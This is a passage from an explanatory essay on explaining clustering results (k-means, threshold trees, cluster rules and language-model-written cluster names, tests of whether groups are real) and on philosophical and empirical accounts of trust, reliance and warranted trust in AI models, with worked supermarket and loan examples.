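A clustering has no correct labels to check against, so if a supermarket divides its customers into two groups, nobody can show that a customer is in the wrong group. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, can ask whether the lender's past predictions came true. The groups also depend on choices the analyst made before running the program, and an explanation that mentions only the customer's features leaves those choices out.

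A customer who hears about the groups might ask three questions. "Why am I in this group?" is about one case, like the applicant's question about the refusal. "What is this group?" calls for a description of everyone in it. "Is this group real?" is about whether the customers really fall into these groups, or whether the analyst could just as well have divided them another way.

### How the groups depend on the analyst's choices

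In k-means, one of the most widely used clustering methods, the analyst chooses a number of groups, k. Each group has a centre, which is the average of its members on every feature. The program looks for the division that makes

cost = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

as small as possible. The sum runs over all cases x, c(x) is the centre of the group that x belongs to, and ‖x − c(x)‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Finding the very best division can take too long, so programs usually alternate between assigning each case to the nearest centre and recalculating the centres, until nothing changes.

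Suppose a supermarket has eight customers and records each one's visits per month and spending in tens of euros. Four customers are at (1,1), (1,1), (4,1) and (1,4), and the other four are at (6,6), (6,6), (3,6) and (6,3). Of all the ways to split the customers into two groups, this one has the smallest sum of squared distances from customers to their group's centre. The first group's centre is (1.75, 1.75). On each feature, three members are 0.75 from the centre and one is 2.25 away, which adds 3 × 0.75² + 2.25² = 6.75 to the sum. The second group adds the same amount on each feature, so the sum is 4 × 6.75 = 27.

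If the analyst enters spending in euros instead, the squared differences in spending become 100 times larger, and the grouping depends almost entirely on spending. In hundreds of euros, it depends almost entirely on visits. The table shows the best two groups for each unit, with "light" for the group containing the two smallest customers and "heavy" for the other.

| Customers | Visits | Spending | Tens of euros | Euros | Hundreds of euros |
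|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | €10 | Light | Light | Light |
| One | 4 | €10 | Light | Light | Heavy |
| One | 1 | €40 | Light | Heavy | Light |
| Two | 6 | €60 | Heavy | Heavy | Heavy |
| One | 3 | €60 | Heavy | Heavy | Light |
| One | 6 | €30 | Heavy | Light | Heavy |

Using one of the units moves half of the customers to different groups, although their shopping has not changed. Analysts often rescale the features so that they all vary by about the same amount. This is also a choice, because it gives a typical difference in visits the same importance as a typical difference in spending.

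The analyst cannot choose the number of groups by minimising the total squared distance between customers and their group's centre. This total falls from 76 with one group to 27 with two, and reaches zero with six, because the eight customers have only six different combinations of visits and spending. The distance measure can also affect the groups. A related method, k-medians, uses medians as centres and adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a single unusual customer has less influence. It produces the same two groups here, but the two methods can produce different groups on other data.

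### Groups that a small tree can define

The exact reason k-means puts a customer in a group is that the customer is closer to that group's centre than to any other. The supermarket could show this on a chart if it used two features, but with 50, the distance depends on all of them and a lay person learns very little from this reason.

Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed using only groups that a small decision tree can define. Each question in their threshold tree is whether one feature is at or below a certain value, and each ending is one group. A tree for k groups has k endings and k − 1 questions, so a customer can work through it by hand if k is small. Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, builds the tree.

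1. Run k-means or a similar method to get k centres, and label each case with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every cut on a single feature that leaves at least one centre on each side. For each cut, count the mistakes, meaning cases that land on the opposite side from their own centre.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, and leave the misplaced cases out of later counts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every part contains only one centre.
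5. Send all the cases down the finished tree, including the misplaced ones. Those that reach the same ending form a new group with a new centre.

The supermarket's centres are (1.75, 1.75) and (5.25, 5.25), with spending again in tens of euros. A cut at "at most two visits" misplaces only the customer at (4,1), while a cut at "at most three visits" misplaces two, so the algorithm chooses the first. Three other cuts also misplace just one customer, and the algorithm could equally pick any of them. The cut at two visits produces groups of three and five members, whose squared distances to their new centres sum to 6 and 29.2. The total is 35.2, about 1.3 times the original 27.

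Every customer now has a short, exact answer, such as "you visit more than twice a month". The answer is completely faithful to the new grouping, but only because the algorithm changed the grouping to fit it. The customer who visits four times and spends €10 used to be with the light shoppers and is now with people who mostly spend €60. This may not matter if the supermarket only wants to send two versions of a leaflet, but it might if the groups determine who gets a discount.

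The supermarket could also keep the original groups and accept a longer explanation with two questions. Customers are light shoppers if they make at most two visits or spend at most €20, and heavy shoppers otherwise. Or it could use a single question that combines both features, since the number of visits plus spending in tens of euros is at most 5 for every light shopper and at least 9 for every heavy one. Argov and Wagner (2025) report in *SPEX* that trees with such combined questions can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though arguably they explain it less well. That seems right for a sum over 50 features. With two features, the sum is easy to calculate, but a customer may reasonably ask what it means.

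Even a tree with simple questions can give an unhelpful explanation. Suppose a shop has four departments, and its customers either buy from exactly one of them or only use the café. A tree that separates these five groups needs four questions, one for each department. A café customer has to answer all four and learns only that they were put in their group because they bought nothing from any department. Dasgupta and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that some data with k groups need k − 1 features and a tree with k − 1 levels, because any shorter tree puts two groups together.

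### Why an ordinary decision tree can fail

An easier approach would be to run k-means, treat the groups as labels and train a standard decision tree to predict them. Dasgupta and colleagues show that the resulting groups can be arbitrarily bad. Their example has 500 cases close to (−2, 0), 500 close to (2, 0), and one each at (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is very large. The best three groups are the two big clumps and the distant pair.

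ID3, a standard algorithm for training decision trees, starts with the cut that gives the most information about the labels. Here, that cut divides the two clumps and also splits the distant pair. A tree with three endings has only one cut left, so it can isolate one of the distant cases, but the other has to share a group with 500 cases far from it. If v is 1,000, the tree gives the right label to 1,001 of the 1,002 cases, but the cost rises from about 8 to nearly a million. The tree looks almost perfect because accuracy measures how many cases are misplaced, not how far away they are. Iterative Mistake Minimization first separates the distant pair from everything else, which causes no mistakes, and then divides the clumps.

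*ExplainCC* (Herath Mudiyanselage, Adriaens and Tatti, 2026) shows that a tree can explain a clustering badly because of which clustering the program found, as well as because of a poor first cut. The paper studies correlation clustering, where pairs of cases are marked as similar or dissimilar and the aim is to minimise disagreements, meaning similar pairs kept apart and dissimilar pairs put together. In one example with six cases, two different clusterings tie for the fewest disagreements, with three each. A tree can define one of them exactly. If the program finds the other, even the most accurate possible tree labels only four of the six cases correctly, and the groups it defines have six disagreements. A developer who explained that clustering afterwards would conclude that a simple explanation required extra disagreements, although a tree could define an equally good clustering exactly.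 Herath Mudiyanselage and colleagues therefore build the tree directly from the data.

The problem in the example with the distant pair may also matter in practice. Argov and Wagner report that CART, a standard decision-tree method, performed poorly on real data in their larger experiments, although earlier experiments on small datasets had suggested that ordinary decision trees did well. They also point out that any tree built from k-means groups will reproduce the faults of those groups. For instance, k-means cannot separate two interlocking crescents of points, because each crescent curves around the other's centre.

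### The price of a simple explanation

The price of explainability measures how much worse the groups can get when an analyst insists on a threshold tree. It is the worst possible ratio of the cost of the best tree-defined groups to the cost of the best unrestricted groups. For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single cut can always keep the k-means cost within 4 times the optimum and the k-medians cost within 2 times. The supermarket's ratio of 1.3 is well within the limit.

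The ratio can get close to 3 when there are many features. In one example, each of d customers scores 0 on a different one of d features and 1 on all the others. Another d customers follow the same pattern with −1 in place of 1. The two groups are obvious to anyone who looks at all the features, but a cut on any single feature puts at least one customer who scores 0 there in the wrong group. This raises the k-means cost by a factor of at least 3(1 − 1/d)², which is 2.4 for ten features and 2.9 for 100.

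The guarantee for more than two groups was very loose at first. For five groups and a tree with four levels, Dasgupta and colleagues' formulas allow a k-medians cost 9 times the original and a k-means cost 162 times the original. In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) nearly settled the question for k-medians. They showed that a tree for k groups can keep the cost to at most 1 + H(k − 1) times the original, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For five groups this is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 3.08. They also constructed data for which even the best tree's cost is close to the natural logarithm of k times the original, so no algorithm can do much better when there are many groups.

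Gupta and colleagues derived the upper limit by analysing a simple algorithm that several earlier papers had proposed independently. The algorithm repeatedly makes a random cut from among those that separate at least two centres. An example shows where the formula comes from. A case is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a much larger distance D from four others, each of which differs from the case on a separate feature. The chance that a random cut separates the case from a given centre is proportional to the distance between them, so the chance that the first cut separates it from its own centre is about 1/(4D). If the first cut removes one of the distant centres instead, the chance at the next cut is about 1/(3D), then 1/(2D), then 1/D as more are removed. A case separated from its own centre ends up with one about D away, so the expected increase in its distance is about 1/4 + 1/3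 + 1/2 + 1, on top of the original distance of 1. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

The price of explainability is higher for k-means because k-means squares the distances, which penalizes a misplaced case much more heavily. Gupta and colleagues showed that this price grows at least in proportion to k, the number of groups, and at most in proportion to k ln ln k. The gap is small, since ln ln k is still below 2 for a thousand groups. Argov and Wagner gave the same bounds as the best known in November 2025. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports a newer result for k-medians, which an AI research agent proved. If either the number of groups or the number of features is fixed, an algorithm can achieve a price of 1 + H(k − 1) without random cuts.

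These bounds describe worst cases, and Gupta and colleagues observe that practical datasets often do have good tree-defined groups. An analyst does not need to rely on the bounds, because the cost is easy to calculate before and after fitting the tree. A supermarket that publishes its tree could also publish the ratio of 1.3 and the number of customers who changed groups.

### Describing a group by its members or by rules

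A tree is less helpful to someone who asks what a group is like. The supermarket could answer by showing a typical member. The light shoppers' centre, at 1.75 visits and €17.50, does not match any actual customer, so the supermarket might show the customer nearest to it, who visits once and spends €10. This gives a quick impression of the group but does not show its limits, so the customer who visits four times could not tell from it why they belong there.

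Prominent members of a cluster can also be unrepresentative. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of cancer papers in which cardiology terms were common throughout but missing from the titles of the most cited papers. A reader who saw only those papers would have misunderstood the cluster.

*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (Ofek, 2024) presents a program that writes rules to describe the groups produced by any clustering method, without changing the groups. In an example based on census records, one rule describes a group as people aged 16 to 35 who score between 4 and 13 on an education scale. This rule covers 92 percent of the group, and 4 percent of the people who fit it belong to other groups. The program reports both figures, which Ofek calls the coverage and the separation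 error.

The supermarket's original light group shows how they trade off against each other.

| Rule for light shoppers | Coverage | Separation error |
|---|---|---|
| At most two visits | 75% | 0% |
| At most four visits | 100% | 20% |
| At most four visits and at most €40 | 100% | 0% |

The third rule is perfect but needs two conditions, and groups in real data may need many more. Printing the error next to the rule is good practice because it shows readers that the rule is a summary, not the reason the program formed the group. The program grouped cases by their distance to the centre, which is not part of the rule.

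Ofek compared Cluster-Explorer with other methods on 98 clusterings. One of the other methods trained a classifier to predict the groups and then used SHAP to explain the classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, this method scored 0.32 and Cluster-Explorer scored 0.84. But the score is an average of coverage, freedom from separation error and brevity, and Cluster-Explorer searches for explanations with these same qualities, so it was likely to score well.

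A study with users is more informative, though small. Twelve computer science students and graduates who knew some data analysis rated explanations on a scale of 1 to 7. Cluster-Explorer's rules averaged 5.92, rules from two other methods averaged 3.71 and 3.42, and typical cluster members averaged 1.7. Participants saw the coverage and error figures for the rules, which probably influenced their ratings. They rated the explanations' quality without having to use them, so the study shows which explanations they preferred but not which ones they understood.

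### Testing whether a group means anything to people

For large collections of text, the usual description of a group is a list of words. A topic model reads many documents and produces topics, each of which assigns a probability to every word. It resembles clustering, except that one document can belong partly to several topics. Researchers used to assume that the topics were meaningful, until Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested this on people. Mayhew (2013), in a presentation also called *Reading Tea Leaves*, sets out the steps of their word-intrusion test:

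1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
2. Add an intruder, which is a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person to find the intruder.

In "deposit, interest, goalkeeper, loan, branch, account", almost anyone will pick "goalkeeper" as the odd one out. If the other five words had nothing in common, people could only guess, and one in six would be right. This test is better than asking people whether a topic makes sense, because they have to show they have noticed what the words share.

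Chang and colleagues found that topic models that better predicted the words of new documents could produce less meaningful topics. A developer who chose the model with the best predictions might therefore give users worse descriptions. Lipton similarly argues that the usual scores do not measure everything people want from a model, but Chang and colleagues have an experiment to support their point.

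The test is a limited way to assess explanations. It can show that people recognise a common theme in five words, but not that the theme fits the topic's documents. It also does not require anyone to state the theme.

### Names written by language models

A name is the shortest description of a group and the easiest to remember. Analysts used to write names themselves or string together typical keywords, but many now ask a language model. Murray and colleagues tested the resulting names on groups of scientific papers in four fields. An annotator saw a group's main journals and papers and had to pick its label from four options, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The three wrong options were labels of other groups in the same field.

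| Field | Correct with keywords | Correct with a model-written name |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Cancer research | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Psychology | 94% | 82% |

Annotators worked faster with the names, but on average were no better at identifying the group. The largest difference in any field was six groups out of 50. The annotators were the paper's authors, and when two of them labelled the same 50 groups, they agreed on 38, so differences of this size may not mean much. They also noticed that they often solved the keyword version by matching a technical term to a title without understanding the subject, so keywords may help a lay reader less than these figures suggest.

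The main risk with language models is that they can write a fluent name for a group that has no recognisable meaning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this. They had grouped descriptive tags from millions of documents into 33,732 concepts, which a language model then named. For each of 100 concepts, they showed annotators, nine in all, a list of words unusually common in the relevant texts and asked them to name the concept and rate how coherent the list was. The annotators found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of their responses, a borderline one in 27 percent and an incoherent list in 17 percent.

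In a second round, eight annotators rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing the names' source. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and other people's names 3.50. Names taken from different but related concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08, so the annotators were not approving every plausible name. The model's lead over people was 0.22 points for the least coherent lists and more than 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues reasonably take this difference as a sign that the model was naming real patterns, since invented names should have done equally well whatever the list.

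The language model is therefore at least as good as people at naming groups that have a theme, but it also names groups that don't. A user who sees only the name cannot tell whether annotators would have called the group incoherent. Madsen and colleagues warn that their study does not certify every name. Murray and colleagues' program checks its names and rewrites any that are duplicates or too vague, but after ten rounds it keeps the latest name even if that name still fails the check. Developers could reduce the risk by allowing the model to output "no clear theme" and by showing the words or rules behind each name.

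A cluster's name can also be accurate but uninformative. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, imagine a cluster of posts about the weather that all come from one automated account repeating the phrase "Check the weather app". The name "Weather app mentions" would be accurate but would tell an analyst almost nothing about what people think of the weather.

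There is little evidence on how lay users interpret any of these descriptions. The word-intrusion test comes closest, because Chang and colleagues recruited people through an online marketplace for small tasks, but it covered topics in text. Ofek's participants had studied computer science, Murray and colleagues did the annotation themselves, and Madsen and colleagues had nine annotators. Nobody in these studies had to explain a group they belonged to, or work out what would move them to another. A supermarket customer might well find a rule easier to use than a name, but these experiments do not show this.

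### Whether the group is real

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, even if the data have no separate groups. Suppose a supermarket has 100 customers, one who visits once a year, one who visits twice, and so on up to 100 visits, with no gaps. If the analyst asks for two groups, k-means will split the customers between 50 and 51 visits, and the rule "at most 50 visits" will describe the split perfectly. Using the rule doesn't make the clustering any worse, its coverage is 100 percent and its separation error is zero. A language model would probably label the groups "occasional shoppers" and "regular shoppers". These scores and labels could convince a customer that there are two kinds of shopper, even though the customer with 50 visits is far more like the one with 51 than the one with 1.

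The silhouette coefficient, a common check, compares each case's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and around 0 when the groups are no better than arbitrary. Ofek used it to discard clusterings that scored below 0.1. The 100 customers would score about 0.6 and pass easily, because most are much closer to their own half than to the other. The check can expose very bad groups, but passing it does not show that there is a gap between the groups.

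Analysts can also test whether groups are stable by repeating the clustering on random parts of the data, from different starting points or with different units, and recording which cases stay together. Among the first supermarket's eight customers, the two smallest stay together under all three units, and so do the two largest. The other four do not have a stable group. For those four, "you are close to the boundary, and a small change in method would move you" would be a more useful answer than any rule. But stability does not prove that groups are separate either, since random samples of the 100 evenly spread customers would nearly always divide near 50.

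Another test compares clustered groups with random ones. Miller and Alexander clustered the short biographies that Twitter users write about themselves into between 2 and 50 groups, and also sorted the same biographies into random groups. A language model named all the groups, then tried to match individual biographies to the names. Clustering had a clear advantage when there were few groups. But its score on a chance-corrected measure of agreement peaked at about 20 groups and then declined, while the score for random groups kept rising and eventually caught up, possibly because of a few outliers. Miller and Alexander suggest using 16 to 22 groups, but no people took part, so that range may not suit human readers. The experiment shows why an analyst should not take a plausible name as evidence that a group's members belong together, since the model named the random groups too.

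Groups can be useful even when no gap separates them. People accept tax bands and age brackets, which divide continuous scales, even though a person of 39 closely resembles one of 40. The supermarket may have good reason to treat frequent and infrequent visitors differently. The accurate answer to the customer with 51 visits is then that the supermarket wanted two groups and the line fell at 50.

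## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Supermarket customers and loan applicants can rarely check a model's output, so often they can only decide whether to trust the model. Developers offer explanations to help with that decision, but whether an explanation can help depends on what trust is.

### Four senses of trust

Lipton considers four things people might mean when they say they trust a model. The simplest is confidence that it will be accurate. If trust means this, Lipton argues, a good enough test score is enough evidence, and interpretability serves no purpose. If a lender's model classified 950 of 1,000 test loans correctly, explaining one of its refusals would not change that score.

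This argument assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the model will meet in use. People who doubt that are concerned with another kind of trust, confidence that the model will serve its real goal in real conditions. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a city decide where to send its police. Officials may trust the forecasts but not trust the model to account for racial bias in its training data, or for its own effects. If the city responds to a forecast by sending more officers to a neighbourhood, they will probably make more arrests there, and the new records may then lead the model to forecast more crime. A test score cannot settle such doubts when the test records contain the same bias, but reading the model might, as it did with the asthma rule.

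People may also feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding has no other use. True and false explanations can both produce this feeling, so putting users at ease is a poor goal for a developer.

Lipton's remaining sense of trust is willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge the same 100 applications and each gets 80 right. If they are wrong about the same 20, the bank loses no accuracy by letting the model decide alone. If they are wrong about different applications, they disagree on 40, and one of them is right each time. An officer who somehow knew which 20 of the model's decisions to overrule could get all 100 right. The bank therefore has a reason to keep the officer only in the second case, even though the model is 80 percent accurate in both.

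A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. The bank could find it by comparing two lists of errors, without any explanation of how the model works. Interpretability is therefore most useful when people doubt that the model serves its real goal. It might also help the officer choose which decisions to overrule, but experiments have to show that it does.

### Betrayal and disappointment

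All of Lipton's senses treat trust as something people can have in a tool, which many philosophers would call reliance. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, gives the example of a lecturer who sees a colleague pass the door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as the signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock and forgot, the lecturer could feel betrayed. People rely on alarm clocks in the same way, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a broken clock disappoints its owner without betraying them.

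Baier thought that trusting someone means relying on that person's goodwill. Trust does not seem to require this, because a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any personal goodwill. Relying on someone's goodwill also does not seem to be enough for trust. The philosopher Richard Holton points out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim.

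Katherine Hawley's account of trust is based on commitment instead of goodwill. She holds that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, whatever their motive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of somebody who always brings too much lunch to work and lets a colleague eat the rest. The colleague relies on the leftovers but has no claim to them. But if the two have arranged to eat together, a colleague who goes hungry can reasonably expect an apology.

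Hawley defines distrust as believing that people have a commitment and not relying on them to meet it. Jason D'Cruz objects with the case of a financier who buys insurance that pays out if borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to do so, but does not seem to distrust them. The definition may need repair, but Hawley's idea of commitment helps explain what the applicant can trust. The lender has commitments to obey the law and follow its own rules, so the applicant can trust or distrust the lender. A formula has no commitments, so on this account people can rely on it but cannot trust or distrust it.

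### Trusting a rope

Nguyen thinks people can also have a kind of trust in objects. Trust in this sense is "an attitude of not questioning" that something will do its job. A novice climber who worries about the rope she is hanging from relies on it without yet trusting it. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope and concentrates on the climb. After an earthquake, people still have to rely on the ground, but some say they no longer trust it.

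Trust as an unquestioning attitude has two layers. Someone who trusts their phone's calendar follows it without wondering whether it is right, and also tends to resist reopening that question. Strong evidence can overcome this resistance, but a person who finds one wrong appointment may check that entry and go on trusting the rest. Unquestioning trust can also begin with careful checking. A climber may decide to trust a rope because it has held many times, and then stop asking whether it will hold.

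Nguyen argues that people have to trust in this way because they cannot question everything they depend on. They let the calendar direct them much as their own memory does, so its failure can feel like a betrayal, whereas a bookshelf's collapse is only annoying. The danger is that errors go unchecked. Nguyen describes a new form of gullibility, in which people build technology into their lives too readily, without considering how it might change what they notice or want.

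This account fits a chatbot user who copies out an answer without questioning it. It also complicates the claim that explanations create trust. A loan officer who examines the reasons for every score is still questioning the model, and so does not fully trust it in Nguyen's sense. Explanations could lead to such trust if the officer read many of them and then stopped checking. Whether that would be good depends on the model.

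### Can anyone trust a model?

The usual argument that people cannot trust a model starts from trust between people. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) divides accounts of such trust into three kinds. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither condition. It does satisfy rational accounts, which define trust as predicting that the other party will perform, but Ryan argues that these describe reliance rather than trust. Ryan was opposing a European Commission expert group that had recommended that people build a relationship of trust with AI. *In AI We Trust* also warns that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it.

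A defender of this view can respond, as the philosopher Sanford Goldberg suggests, that people who feel betrayed by a device are really holding its designers to account. Nguyen replies that climbers who wonder about an old rope are concerned with how people have used it since it left the factory, not with the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine-learning models often don't understand how their products work, so confidence in a model cannot consist only of confidence in its makers.

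Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, adds that if only agents can be trusted, people also lose a way of saying that they distrust a machine. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that because philosophers disagree about what trust between people is, anyone who applies one of their accounts to machines has to justify the choice. Ferrario starts with reliance instead and treats trust as a matter of degree, which is higher when a person relies on a system with less monitoring. On this account, a loan officer who rechecks one in fifty of a model's scores trusts it much more than one who rechecks every score.

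Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "trust", and both sides can be right about the lender. A loan officer may have stopped questioning the model, a habit that Nguyen's account describes well. If the model then wrongly rejects applicants, their complaint is against the lender, not the formula. Ryan's worry is justified when a company asks people to trust its model without saying who will be accountable for its mistakes.

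The choice of account also affects whether trust needs explanations. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanations but are not appropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds do not require them. Ning Fan objects that opacity makes a system unfit for trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, agrees with Baron that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive grounds, such as a good record. This seems right as long as new cases resemble the old ones. The pneumonia network's good record, for example, came from patients whom doctors had already treated, so it might not hold for untreated patients.

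### Trusting a model to do something in particular

The statement "I trust this model" doesn't specify what the speaker trusts the model to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposes definitions that make this explicit.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The model's actions could harm the user, and the user knows it | A loan officer may approve someone who defaults |
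| Contract | What the user trusts the model to do | "Predict defaults correctly" or "treat all races equally" |
| Trustworthiness | The model's ability to keep the contract | The model does predict defaults correctly |
| Trust | Believing the model trustworthy and accepting the vulnerability | The officer approves the loan on the strength of the score |
| Warranted trust | Trust that the model's trustworthiness causes | The officer would trust the model less if it predicted worse |

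A contract in this sense does not have to be written down. Jacovi and colleagues adapt the idea from Hawley and another philosopher, Jonathan Tallant, and like the word because it implies that the developer has an obligation. A model can be trustworthy for one contract and not for another. The crime forecasts in Lipton's example might satisfy a contract for accuracy but not one for fairness.

Because the definition of trust includes vulnerability, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust if they have nothing to lose. The definition also fits some non-expert users badly. Jacovi and colleagues say that applicants can trust a credit model if they can choose whether to use it, but a person who needs a loan may not have that choice.

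Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and colleagues count distrust as a success when a model cannot fulfil its contract. People who learned that the classifier of religious messages treated the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism had good reason to distrust it.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, as when a doctor wins a patient's confidence by citing respectable studies. The user must understand how the model really reasons and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. A lay person who doesn't know how an expert should judge a case cannot gain intrinsic trust, however simple the model is. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. For a model, the evidence could be test results, performance in use or an expert's opinion, and it is only as reliable as the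 method of evaluation. Extrinsic trust does not require users to understand the model, so it is probably more realistic for most lay users.

### A model that is right half the time

Jacovi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that trusting a model to be correct involves more than its overall accuracy. In it, a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. But its errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals to the user.

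Suppose a bank tests a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on 100 people who rent their homes and 100 who own them. The model predicts correctly for 90 renters and 10 owners, which is half of the borrowers. A loan officer who knows only the overall figure should ignore the model, but one who knows the figure for each group can follow its predictions for renters and reverse them for owners.

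| What the officer does | Renters right | Owners right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model for everyone | 90 | 10 | 100 (50%) |
| Follows it for renters and tosses a coin for owners | 90 | 50 | 140 (70%) |
| Follows it for renters and does the opposite for owners | 90 | 90 | 180 (90%) |

The model has not changed, but the officer can now predict when it will be right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that when people talk about trusting a model to be correct, they are really concerned with whether they can tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Lipton's point about handing over control also depends on which cases the model gets wrong.

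The example supports explanations less than it may seem to, because the bank could find the pattern by counting errors separately for renters and owners, without learning anything about how the model works. An explanation would be more useful if nobody had thought to compare those two groups, or if the bank wanted to know why the model fails on owners and whether it will keep failing. The officer in the last row relies on the model continuing to fail on owners. If the developer fixed the model so that it was right about 90 percent of owners, that officer would be wrong about 90 percent of them.

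### The right level of trust by luck

To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment with three steps.

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how well it can keep its contract, for instance by making its predictions worse or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

Officers' trust in a model is warranted to the extent that it would change if the model's predictions got worse. Suppose they trust a model because its screen looks professional. Good models often come with professional-looking screens, because well-funded companies can afford both. But if the predictions got worse and the screen stayed the same, these officers would trust the model as much as before, so their trust is unwarranted.

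The result of such an experiment depends on what people have a chance to notice. Loan officers who never learn which borrowers defaulted could not react to worse predictions, however careful they were. Jacovi and colleagues describe methods for measuring warranted trust as underdeveloped.

Trust is calibrated when its level matches how well the model performs. Jacovi and colleagues treat calibrated trust as nearly the same as warranted trust, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) separate them in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, which covers 65 papers. They call trust at the right level "appropriate" and reserve "calibrated" for trust that people have corrected over time. They point out that appropriate trust need not be warranted, as when an online shop's polished design wins the trust of customers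 who know nothing about its products. If the products happen to be good, that trust is at the right level by luck.

Three hypothetical loan officers illustrate how the level of trust and its cause can vary independently. Their model is right 90 percent of the time until a faulty update lowers its accuracy to 60 percent.

| What the officer goes by | Accuracy the officer expects before the update | Accuracy the officer expects after it |
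|---|---|---|
| The professional-looking screen | 90% | 90% |
| A monthly test on unusually easy cases | 95% | 70% |
| A monthly test on typical cases | 90% | 60% |

Before the update, the first officer's trust is perfectly calibrated but unwarranted, and comparing the officer's expectations with the model's results would not reveal the problem. After the update, this trust is far too high. The second officer's trust is warranted, because it falls when the model gets worse, but it is never calibrated. Only the third officer's trust is both warranted and calibrated.

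An explanation can warrant trust in a model only if it depends on how the model behaves. A program that merely imitates old refusal letters will keep writing "insufficient income" however bad the lender's model becomes, so any trust its letters inspire is unwarranted. If the lender instead reruns the model to produce a statement such as "without the late payment, your score would be 20", a change in the model could change the number. Even then, the applicant's trust would respond only if they had some idea of what the number ought to be.

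## Trusting a model and checking it

A loan officer can test a model every month on typical cases. A refused applicant cannot do this, but may be able to check details such as whether the lender recorded a late payment correctly. The checks available to a person depend on which of three questions they are asking.

| Question | How to find out | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer right? | Compare it with the facts, or follow a proof | A lay user, for some answers |
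| Does the model perform well over many cases? | Compare many outputs with known outcomes | Developers, auditors and others with records |
| Does it reach its answers in an acceptable way? | Read the model, or change a feature such as race and run it again | Experts with access to the model |

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) draws part of this distinction by treating transparency as a property of the whole system and verifiability as a property of a single piece of advice. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model that predicts loan default from an applicant's neighbourhood might be right about this applicant and accurate over thousands of others, but still be unacceptable because neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

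Lay users learn little from their own experience about how a model performs over many cases. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of giving 20 right answers in a row. For a better estimate, users have to trust whoever ran the tests. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) distinguishes three relationships here: the user's trust in the model, the developer's trust in the model, and the user's trust in the developer. One can exist without another, just as a country may be sure that its rival's nuclear weapons work without trusting the rival.

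### Fok and Weld's argument

Explanations are supposed to help people decide when to follow a model's advice. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the model's answer. Their argument covers decisions in which a model makes a recommendation and a person has the final say. The goal is complementary performance, in which the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

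1. To do better than both, the person has to follow the model when it is right and overrule it in at least some cases when it is wrong.
2. A person who cannot tell these cases apart can only follow the model blindly or ignore it, and neither policy beats the better of the two.
3. An explanation helps the person tell them apart only if it makes the answer easier to verify.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which does not show that the answer is right.
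5. In most tasks, no explanation of any kind would make verification easy.
6. Explanations therefore rarely produce complementary performance.

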